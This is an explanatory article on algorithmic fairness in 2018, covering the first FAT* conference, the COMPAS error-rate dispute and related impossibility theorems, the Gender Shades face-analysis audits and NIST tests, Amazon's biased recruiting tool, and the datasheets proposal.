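# AI ethics and algorithmic fairness in 2018: the first FAT* conference, Gender Shades and corporate AI principles

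## What counts as fair: the first FAT* conference

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people, and of what to do when some groups fare worse than others. Researchers had discussed it in workshops for several years before it got its own conference in 2018, FAT* (the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, pronounced "fat star"). The subject also reached a wider public that year, through a study of commercial face-analysis software and pressure on technology companies over bias, personal data and military work.

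Most of the systems at issue are classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, usually after learning from labelled examples called training data. A bank might train one on records of old loans, each marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and then use it to sort new applicants. The program will flag some people who would have repaid and pass some who will default. Training does not ensure that these mistakes fall evenly on men and women, or on black and white applicants, and people who want them to fall evenly can mean different things by "evenly".

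### The COMPAS dispute

A dispute that began in 2016 illustrates the difference. COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted any score above the "low" band as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of black defendants had received such a score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who reoffended, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of black defendants.

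Northpointe replied that a high score meant the same thing for black and white defendants. ProPublica's own counts are roughly consistent with this, since 63% of black defendants with higher scores were arrested again, compared with 59% of white defendants. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, Flores and colleagues argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had failed to show any racial bias in the tool.

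Three terms are enough to state the disagreement. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged. The *predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. Both sides calculated correctly, but ProPublica compared the groups' false positive rates, which were far apart, while Northpointe compared their predictive values, which were close.

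### Why the measures come apart

In a hypothetical example, a system is used on two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, it catches 80% of the true cases, and 80% of the people it flags are true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True cases (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| People wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Predictive value | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
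| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

People without the outcome are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B. If the operator tries to fix this by loosening the standard for group B until its false positive rate is also 20%, the system wrongly flags 160 people there instead of 40. If it still catches the same 160 true cases, half of its flags in group B are wrong. The false positive rates now match, but a flag is no longer equally likely to be correct in both groups.

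Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relation into one formula. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the predictive value, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the system misses. Then

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

This follows from counting. The system correctly flags a share p(1 − FNR) of the whole group. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share wrongly flagged, and dividing the result by 1 − p gives the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome who are flagged. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

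In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value (61%) and miss rate (37%) for both groups, the figures ProPublica found for all defendants together, the formula would give false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The observed rates were 45% and 23%, so on this calculation the difference in base rates accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap. The rest arises because COMPAS flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

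Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities rather than yes-or-no flags. They considered three fairness conditions. Scores should be *calibrated* within each group, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk turn out to be true cases. True cases should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who are not true cases. No scoring method can meet all three conditions unless the two groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

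The conflict between the three conditions follows from two lines of algebra. Calibration requires a group's average score to equal its base rate p. If true cases average y and everyone else averages x, then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). When x and y are the same for both groups, only one value of p satisfies that equation, so the groups must have equal base rates unless x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to a judge's private estimates too, so returning to human judgement does not avoid the conflict.

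### Two days in New York

FAT*, now called ACM FAccT, met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school. It grew out of FAT/ML, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that had run for over four years, and out of smaller workshops on recommender systems, language processing and other subjects. The asterisk is a computing wildcard that stands for the different endings of the workshops' names. The organisers' press release announced over 450 attendees, 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials. The funders included Google, Facebook Research, the MacArthur Foundation, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and the company H2O.ai. Ekstrand's *CFP*, the call for papers for the following year, put the acceptance rate at 25%.

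Several speakers were not computer scientists. According to the programme kept by ACM FAccT, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman gave a keynote on when discrimination is wrong, and a lawyer from New York's Legal Aid Society helped to explain pre-trial detention to programmers in a tutorial.

The tutorial most closely related to the COMPAS dispute was Narayanan (2018), *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that the search for one true definition was a mistake, because "technical considerations cannot adjudicate moral debates", and that the field should welcome the growing number of definitions. Each definition embodies values, and different people have reason to care about different ones. A judge wants to know how many of the defendants marked high-risk will reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the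 chance of being marked high-risk anyway.

Narayanan also questioned the base rates, which the theorems take as given. According to notes on the talk, *21 fairness definitions and their politics* (2019), he gave three common reasons for a difference between groups: skewed measurement, the effects of past prejudice such as cycles of poverty, and intrinsic differences. Measurement matters a good deal for COMPAS because the data record arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often black defendants offend.

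Narayanan's position is hard to fault logically, but a list of 21 definitions gives practitioners little help in choosing one. Later that year, *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, a tutorial at the large machine-learning conference ICML, warned that nearly all the prominent definitions could do serious harm when used as an objective. In November, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) called the field's terminology "wildly inconsistent" and set out to catalogue it. The setting can narrow the choice. For instance, flagging equal proportions of each group is a reasonable aim in hiring or university admissions, but Chouldechova found it hard to justify for predicting reoffending and left it out of her analysis.

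### The price of a constraint

Once somebody has picked a definition, how much accuracy does it cost? Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, answered that question and won one of the conference's two best-paper awards. Take hiring, and suppose a classifier left to itself accepts more men than women. For each applicant x it estimates the probability η(x) that the applicant is suitable, and it accepts everyone above a fixed bar c. In a preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), the two derived the best classifier under a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It accepts an applicant when

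$$\eta(x) > c + \lambda\,(g(x) - k)$$

Here g(x) is the probability that the applicant is a man given the application, k is a constant, and λ sets how much weight fairness gets. The threshold rises for applications that seem to come from men and falls for the rest. If the application states the applicant's sex, the rule reduces to two fixed thresholds, one for men and one for women. An employer can estimate η and g once and then adjust λ without retraining.

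The cost of fairness is then the lowest error possible under the constraint minus the lowest error possible without it. Tightening the constraint never reduces this cost, but the cost can stay at zero up to a point. That point depends on how closely the features that predict suitability are related to those that predict sex. Where they have little to do with each other, the constraint can be tightened a good deal without raising the lowest possible error.

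This makes a vague worry measurable. But "accuracy" here means agreement with the recorded labels. If past managers underrated women and their ratings are the labels, some of the accuracy an employer gives up is only agreement with those managers' mistakes.

### A hotline in Pittsburgh

The other best paper was about a system in daily use. Staff on the child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, must decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect, often when no one has visited the family. Since August 2016 they have had a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide. In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) described how they built the tool and what happened when the county used it.

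The score ranks children by their estimated probability of being removed from home within two years if the county investigates. The team picked removal because it is easy to observe and because hotline staff do not decide it. If the tool had predicted something the staff control, their trust in the score could have made its predictions come true. The deployed model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on 71 features from county records, including earlier referrals, welfare, jail and mental health. It did not use the content of the call. A score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" investigation, though a supervisor could cancel it.

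The team tested a close copy of the model on 14,417 investigated referrals and found it badly calibrated by race at the top of the scale. Among children with a score of 20, the county had removed about 50% of the black children and 30% of the white ones. So the model overstated the risk for white children relative to black children, contrary to what most critics would have guessed. But officials and courts decide which children to remove, and if they remove black children more readily, that would skew the comparison. The paper also reports that in the original evaluation, siblings from a single call could land in both the training data and the test data, which made the model look more accurate than it was.

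How hotline staff used the score mattered at least as much. Supervisors cancelled nearly one in four mandatory investigations, some far more often than others, and decisions tracked the staff's own risk ratings more closely than the tool's score. Even a perfectly calibrated score does little for equal treatment if people consult it selectively, and Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that "fairness is a process property, not just a model property".

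They could not yet say whether the tool made screening fairer. For most of the calls that staff had dismissed, nobody knew what an investigation would have led to, so they had no outcome to check the score against. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared changes in decisions across groups before and after the tool arrived, and found that it had reduced racial disparities in screening. Two of the three helped to build the tool, which is a reason to want a replication, but their design is much stronger than anything available in 2018. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) described the tool as still in use.

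### Is prediction the right aim?

The hotline paper proposes a thought experiment, the "oracle test", which considers what worries would remain if an oracle could predict with certainty which children the county will remove. Quite a few would. Removal may be a poor stand-in for maltreatment, and the oracle's predictions would not show why a family is at risk or whether any help would change the outcome. Perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions to the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, so no fairness metric could detect these problems.

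In *Interventions over Predictions*, a paper presented at FAT*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argued that the debate over COMPAS had conceded too much by treating risk scores as forecasts. American courts have used some form of risk assessment since the 1920s, at first to choose treatments for offenders. From the 1970s the tools relied on facts that no treatment can alter, such as age and criminal record, because those predict well. Later versions added things a programme might change, such as employment or drug use, but kept the same statistics. Regression finds factors associated with reoffending, but a probation officer cannot learn from it whether finding someone a job will prevent any. Barabas and colleagues wanted to use machine learning to pick out candidate factors and causal inference, the family of methods for estimating what an intervention does, to test them. They also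 cited evidence that high bail, which often keeps people in jail before trial, raises reoffending in the long run, so detaining someone as a risk may make them more likely to reoffend.

But a judge has to decide now whether to release or detain a defendant, and any such decision rests on a forecast, stated or not. Causal evidence also takes much longer to collect than correlations. The objection is strongest where a high score leads to punishment. Chouldechova points out that some scores, including one in the federal courts, are meant to direct help to people at high risk, and there a forecast and an intervention can work together.

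### Benthall's criticism, and what became of it

Sebastian Benthall, a research scientist at New York University, criticised the conference as a whole in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*. He described a "mathematization of ethics", with Menon and Williamson as the prime example, and noted that few papers directly criticised large technology companies, while many looked at software that city governments use. He saw well-meaning people offering "technical band-aids to what are actually systemic social and economic problems", though he praised the hotline study and the paper by Barabas and her co-authors for going further.

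He was mostly right about the companies. Only three of the 17 papers in the proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), deal with them: two on discrimination in online advertising and the Gender Shades study of commercial face analysis.

Benthall's complaint about mathematics is weaker, and his own essay contains the best reply to it. He grants that the impossibility results exposed fairness as "an inherently political question with no compelling scientific answer", and it took mathematics to establish that. Without the formula and the theorem, ProPublica and Northpointe could have gone on accusing each other of bad statistics indefinitely. Benthall's complaint does hold against work that stops at the formula and takes the surrounding institution for granted.

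People at the centre of the conference soon made much the same point. Sorelle Friedler, who had co-chaired the 2018 programme, wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* with Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and two others for the next meeting. Its abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Fairness and Fatness* (2018), criticises the habit of defining fairness within a technical module, apart from the society that will use it. The call for papers that Ekstrand circulated had a track for law, policy and "Humanistic/Critical Analysis". In 2020 the organisers added "critiquing and rethinking" sessions, which Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, described as an attempt to open up discussion across disciplines.

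The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, in 2019 and was renamed ACM FAccT right after the 2020 meeting. It is now many times its original size. The 2026 meeting ran from 25 to 28 June in Montréal (UT Austin School of Information, 2026). Its programme chairs reported a record 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325 (FAccT, 2026). The next meeting is due to run from 21 to 24 June 2027, and the ACM FAccT call for papers lists critical, legal and philosophical research alongside algorithmic work.

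## Unequal error rates in face analysis: Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a FAT* paper, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. *The New York Times* covered the paper two weeks before the conference opened. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies they tested.

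Guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who they are. A gender classifier assigns one of two preset labels to a single photograph. A face recognition program compares two photographs by turning each face into a list of numbers and scoring how similar the lists are. It reports a match if the score passes a threshold. Gender Shades tested only gender classifiers, but many people cited it as evidence against face recognition, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The introduction to Gender Shades may have encouraged this, since it discusses police use of face recognition at some length.

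### A benchmark of politicians

Buolamwini and Gebru needed a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing systems, but existing benchmarks contained few dark-skinned faces. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015 as a geographically diverse collection, had 500 subjects, of whom 79.6% were lighter-skinned and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. In Adience, a gender-classification benchmark from 2014, 86.2% of subjects were lighter-skinned.

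Gender Shades used a new dataset, built from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Politicians are public figures, their parliaments post photographs under permissive licences, and these parliaments have an unusually high share of women. The portraits are also easy to classify, because the sitters cooperate and mostly face the camera in good light.

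Gender Shades sorted faces by skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many skin tones. It used the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk, and a dermatologist assigned the final label for each face. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The scale is coarse for dark skin, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white. The gender labels were based on names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance, and had only two categories, as did those used by the products.

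In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer-vision company. This was an *algorithmic audit*, a test of a system's outputs. They could not see the products' code or training data, and the companies' documentation gave no accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks. The table shows the *subgroup error rate*, the share of a group's members the product mislabelled.

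| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darker women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Gender Shades writes the error rate as "1-PPV", where "PPV" is the share of a group that the program labelled correctly. This is confusing after the COMPAS dispute, because PPV usually means positive predictive value. In that usual sense, the PPV of the label "female" in a group made up only of women is always 100%, even if the program calls many of them men.

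"Gender Shades" appears to have swapped the names of two measures, true positive rate and positive predictive value. Microsoft's product correctly labelled 89.3% of the women and 97.4% of the men, so the true positive rate for women was 89.3%. The paper lists it as 96.5%. Given the numbers of women and men in the benchmark, that is about the share of faces the product called female that were women, which is the positive predictive value. The swap doesn't affect the error rates in the table.

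### How an average hides a gap

The four groups are *intersectional subgroups*, which combine two or more traits. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term intersectionality in 1989 to describe how several kinds of disadvantage can combine in one person's experience. Looking at one trait at a time would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

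A single average hides even more, and how much depends on who is in the test. Darker women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, darker men 25.0%, lighter women 23.3% and lighter men 30.3%. Weighting IBM's four error rates by those shares gives its overall figure:

$$0.213(34.7) + 0.250(12.0) + 0.233(7.1) + 0.303(0.3) \approx 12.1\%$$

In IJB-A the shares were 4.4%, 16.0%, 20.2% and 59.4%. With the same four error rates, the average becomes

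$$0.044(34.7) + 0.160(12.0) + 0.202(7.1) + 0.594(0.3) \approx 5.1\%$$

The second figure is a calculated illustration. IJB-A's photographs vary more in pose and lighting, so the real error rates on them could well be higher. But the calculation shows that a product's accuracy can rise from 88% to 95% with no change to the software or to its error rate for darker-skinned women. A company that saw only the 95% would have had little reason to look further. Reporting results by group is also the idea behind model cards, a documentation format researchers proposed later in 2018.

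### Is skin colour the cause?

The audit established that the products failed more often on darker-skinned women, but the reason is harder to determine because skin type nearly coincides with continent in this benchmark. About 570 of the 589 darker-skinned politicians served in African parliaments, and about 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned ones served in European parliaments. Other differences between the two sets of portraits, such as cameras, hairstyles and face shapes, could therefore contribute.

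Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether differences between the photographs could explain the unequal error rates. The European portraits tended to be sharper and vary less in pose, but South Africa's had comparable resolution, and its parliament had both lighter and darker members. Among South Africans alone, Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women and no one else. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of the darker women and IBM 33.1%, and neither mislabelled any lighter women.

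That comparison includes only about 27 lighter women. Although none were misclassified, the true error rate for this group could still be as high as about 10%. Even 10% is far below the rates for darker women, so I doubt image quality explains most of the gap.

 Comparing South Africans with one another still leaves facial features and hairstyles tangled up with skin tone, though.

Skin tone alone may not explain the errors Face++ made. It classified darker men as accurately as lighter men, which would be odd if dark skin simply made a face harder to analyse. One possible explanation is that the program tended to label unfamiliar faces "male", which would produce errors on darker women and none on darker men.

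In December 2018, IBM researchers directly tested the effect of skin tone. For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) built a close copy of the benchmark and changed the skin in each photograph but not the rest of the face. Because nearly all the variation in skin tone was in brightness, they adjusted the brightness of the skin, either by a uniform shift or by optimal transport, a slower method that gave more realistic pictures. They then ran the altered photographs through IBM's own classifier.

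Lightening the skin corrected the label for 5 of the 212 darker women with the uniform shift and 9 with optimal transport. Darkening the skin of 296 lighter women produced no new errors with the uniform shift and 2 with optimal transport. Muthukumar and her co-authors concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. This is a little too strong, because the classifier had originally mislabelled only about 35 of the darker women, so lightening removed roughly a seventh to a quarter of the errors. Skin tone may play some part, though probably not the main one.

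The researchers also tested whether hair explained the errors. IBM's classifier correctly classified 92% of the darker women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. But when the researchers cropped out the hair and used other classifiers, darker women still had the highest error rate. They then looked for the smallest part of a face that was enough to get the label "female", and found mainly lips, eyes and cheeks, often with makeup. They had to use their own simple network for this, trained on photographs of celebrities, so this result is weak evidence about commercial products.

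The experiment points to facial structure rather than skin colour as the likely cause of the errors, but the disparity remains. In the same study, IBM's classifier misclassified 17.5% of darker women and 1.5% of lighter women. Adjusting exposure or skin colour would therefore help little, and Muthukumar and colleagues called for training data with more varied faces, drawn from different ethnicities, professions and economic backgrounds. Buolamwini and Gebru had already raised the possibility that darker skin was correlated with "facial geometries or gender display norms" that were rarer in the training data.

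### What the audit changed

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to all three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the names in February. Security researchers give similar advance notice when they find a flaw in software. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. On 21 August 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, adding products from Amazon and a small company called Kairos.

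| Error rate on darker women | May 2017 | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Overall error rates at the original three companies also fell, by 6 to 8 percentage points. The companies did not face the trade-off between fairness and accuracy that theorists had analysed at the same conference, presumably because their products were still far from the best possible performance.

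It is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the audit. The results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that naming companies mattered, but nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. The companies could also have tuned their products to this particular test. Buolamwini and Gebru had not released the benchmark, but the portraits were on public websites and the IBM researchers easily made a near-copy.

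A reported error rate also depends on which answers the company counts. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker women on its own replica of the test, a fifth of the rate in the retest, but it counted only answers for which the software's confidence was above 99%.

Amazon's result drew attention because the company was promoting its face software to police. When the American Civil Liberties Union had earlier tested the software's face recognition, Amazon replied that people would be much worse off if society outlawed new technology because some might abuse it. This is an argument against a proposed ban, and it does not address the error rates.

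In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) examined whether companies had improved their software generally or only on the task that earlier audits had criticized. In October 2019, they tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier audits had not covered Clarifai. For gender, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft and 0.50 at Amazon, but 19.1 at Clarifai. For age, where a guess within eight years counted as correct, the gaps at Microsoft and Amazon were about 29 points. The paper suggested that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

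The gender results fit that suggestion well. The age results are harder to interpret, because there was no earlier measurement for comparison and the celebrities' ages differed by subgroup. The lighter women averaged 32 and the darker men 41. Clarifai's age gap was also smaller, at 11 points, without any audit to prompt it, but its age guesses were poor overall.

### The surveillance objection

If a company closes every gap in error rates, its software may become more effective for surveillance of the people it used to misclassify. Raji and colleagues, who include both Gender Shades authors, pointed out that companies were offering these products to American police, immigration and military agencies, and that police already single out people of colour for extra scrutiny.

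Closing the gaps also requires photographs of faces, and companies have not always asked permission to use them. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photos without the consent of the people in them. A startup made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to images of millions of citizens' faces, from sources that included security cameras and a national facial database. Some tasks may be harmful even when the software performs them well. Gender classification, for instance, has no category for non-binary people, however accurate it is.

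The objection is right that accuracy alone cannot justify a use. A lower error rate protects people from false accusations, but it does not help a protester whom the police identify correctly. The objection is less convincing as a reason not to audit, since companies were selling the products anyway and a bad result gives opponents evidence. Raji and colleagues saw audits as a way to delay or stop deployment, and warned lawmakers against treating a good result as proof that a product is safe.

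Shareholders who wanted Amazon to stop selling face recognition to police cited Gender Shades, as did Kamala Harris, then a senator, in several letters to federal agencies. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019 and left the market in June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States. That same month, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Withdrawing a product from public access also makes it harder to audit. Kairos put its service behind an expensive paywall after the 2018 retest, and business customers can keep using a product that outsiders can no longer afford to test.

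### Testing face recognition itself

NIST's 2019 report provided evidence on face recognition, which Gender Shades did not test. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. They counted false negatives, where an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person, and false positives, where it matches photographs of two different people.

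False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, while false positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. In the application photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had more false positives than men, but this difference was smaller than the one by race. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter.

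The harm from an error depends on how face recognition is used. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them can try again, while a false positive in a police search can lead to a false accusation. In searches of 1.6 million mugshots, NIST found more false positives for African American women. Some algorithms did not show this difference, and the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

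Better photographs would only partly fix these unequal error rates. *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's web page of results, attributes many false negatives to poor images, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, but false positives occur even with excellent photographs. Operators usually set one similarity threshold for everybody, so if an algorithm gives higher scores to unrelated people from one region, it will falsely match more of them.

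Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, but large differences between groups remain. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, Grother (2026) presented results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, roughly 15 times the rate.

Other algorithms do better or far worse. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) covers searches for people who are not in the database, where any match is a false alarm. In one example, the false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. In another, an algorithm's rates for the other groups were all within 3 times its rate for Eastern European women. NIST cautions that these ratios depend on who is in the database. This one held a little over three times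 as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances for a false match but explains only a small part of a 200-fold difference. Buyers can avoid much of the disparity by checking these figures when they choose an algorithm.

### Auditing invented faces

Auditors now also test programs that create faces. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests three image generators with prompts for a person with a particular job, home town or surname. These features serve as *proxies* for race because they are correlated with it. The researchers generated 100 images for each of 150 prompts and compared the apparent race of the people in them with US census data.

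All three generators produced too few Black people by that standard. Google's Imagen 4 Fast fell short on every prompt with a census share above 5%. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned the race labels. It agreed with two human raters slightly less often than they agreed with each other. It was unreliable on Hispanic faces, so the results for Black people are more trustworthy than those for Hispanic people.

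Gender Shades could count errors because every portrait had a correct label. Errors can't be counted this way in generated pictures of imaginary lawyers, which have no correct label. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, and Mucher and colleagues let schools and other buyers decide whether an image generator should match that figure or show a more equal profession.

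## Bias learned from data, and proposals to document it: Amazon's recruiting tool, datasheets and model cards

Buolamwini and Gebru had no access to the face-analysis programs' training data, so they could only guess what the programs had learned from. In October 2018, a news story gave an inside account of how Amazon's recruiting software had learned a bias from its data. The same year, researchers proposed two standard documents, one for datasets and one for models, that might help people find such problems earlier.

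### Amazon's recruiting tool

On 10 October, Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to review job applicants' résumés. Arab News (2018) also ran the story. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates. Some sources said the tool rated people from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

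The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the models were not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but this did not rule out other forms of discrimination. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

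All of this comes from five unnamed people. Amazon has published neither the data nor the models, so outsiders don't know how large the gap between men and women was. The sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon first declined to comment, and later said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Both statements could be true if looking at the tool's recommendations doesn't count as using it to evaluate candidates.

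The sources also said that the models often recommended unqualified people, that the results were almost random, and that executives lost hope in the project. Retellings soon left out these problems. Two days after the story, *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman, 2018), a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, said that Amazon had ended the project after a year, when the discrimination became clear. The tool could have been both biased and inaccurate, since a ranking can be useless for finding good engineers and still put women lower on average.

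### How proxies work

Nothing in the story suggests that the models received applicants' sex as an input, but they could infer it from proxies, such as words more common on men's résumés than on women's.

Suppose a company has 1,000 past applicants, 800 men and 200 women, all equally able. Its managers hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The word "women's" appears on 40 of the women's résumés and none of the men's. "Executed" appears on half of the men's résumés and a fifth of the women's. The managers paid no attention to either word.

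| | Applicants | Hired | Share hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With "women's" | 40 | 4 | 10.0% |
| Without "women's" | 960 | 176 | 18.3% |
| With "executed" | 440 | 84 | 19.1% |
| Without "executed" | 560 | 96 | 17.1% |

A program trained only on résumé words and hiring decisions will learn that "women's" lowers an applicant's chances and "executed" raises them. If the company then deletes "women's" from the program's vocabulary, "executed" still gives men an advantage.

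A single verb is weak evidence of an applicant's sex, but several together can be strong evidence. In this example, "executed" is 2.5 times as common on men's résumés as on women's. If five verbs follow the same pattern independently, a résumé with none of them has about a 72% chance of being a woman's, although women are only 20% of applicants. Amazon's models could combine 50,000 terms, and its engineers could neutralise only the ones they had noticed. Deleting every term correlated with sex would be a poor solution, because some of them, such as experience with a particular programming language, may matter for the job.

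A mostly male pool of applicants does not create this bias by itself. If the managers had hired 20% of both sexes, applicants with the word "women's" on their résumés would have been hired at the same rate as everyone else, and the program would have learned nothing from the word. Either past decisions favoured men, or the program selected for something other than good hiring prospects. Goodman describes the second possibility, software that searches for résumés resembling those of existing engineers. A male majority among those engineers is enough to bias such software, because words typical of men are also typical of the engineers' résumés.

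Reuters did not report which method Amazon used, and the remedy depends on the method. Adding more women's résumés would help a program that looks for resemblance to earlier résumés, but would do little for one that learns from biased decisions, since each new résumé would come with another biased decision.

Race has proxies too. Goodman lists postcodes, languages and membership of a Black student union as possible ones. Removing names does not remove such clues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine language models which found that the prose of de-identified résumés still revealed demographic identity.

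American law prohibits hiring tools that disproportionately screen out women, even if nobody intended it. But Goodman points out that applicants who never get an interview can rarely identify the practice that led to their rejection, so few sue. Documentation could help applicants or a regulator start looking for that practice.

### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first posted in March 2018, proposed that every dataset should come with a *datasheet*, a document answering set questions about how the dataset was made and what it is fit for. The idea comes from electronics, where each capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, because real capacitors depart from the textbook ideal in ways that matter in some circuits but not in others. Datasets are likewise used in systems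 that their creators never see.

The questions fall into seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset.

| Group | Example, in shortened form |
| --- | --- |
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and for what purpose? |
| Composition | Does it identify subpopulations, and how are they distributed? |
| Collection | Did the people in it consent? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators save the raw data? |
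| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use it? |
| Distribution | What licence applies? |
| Maintenance | Will the creators correct errors? |

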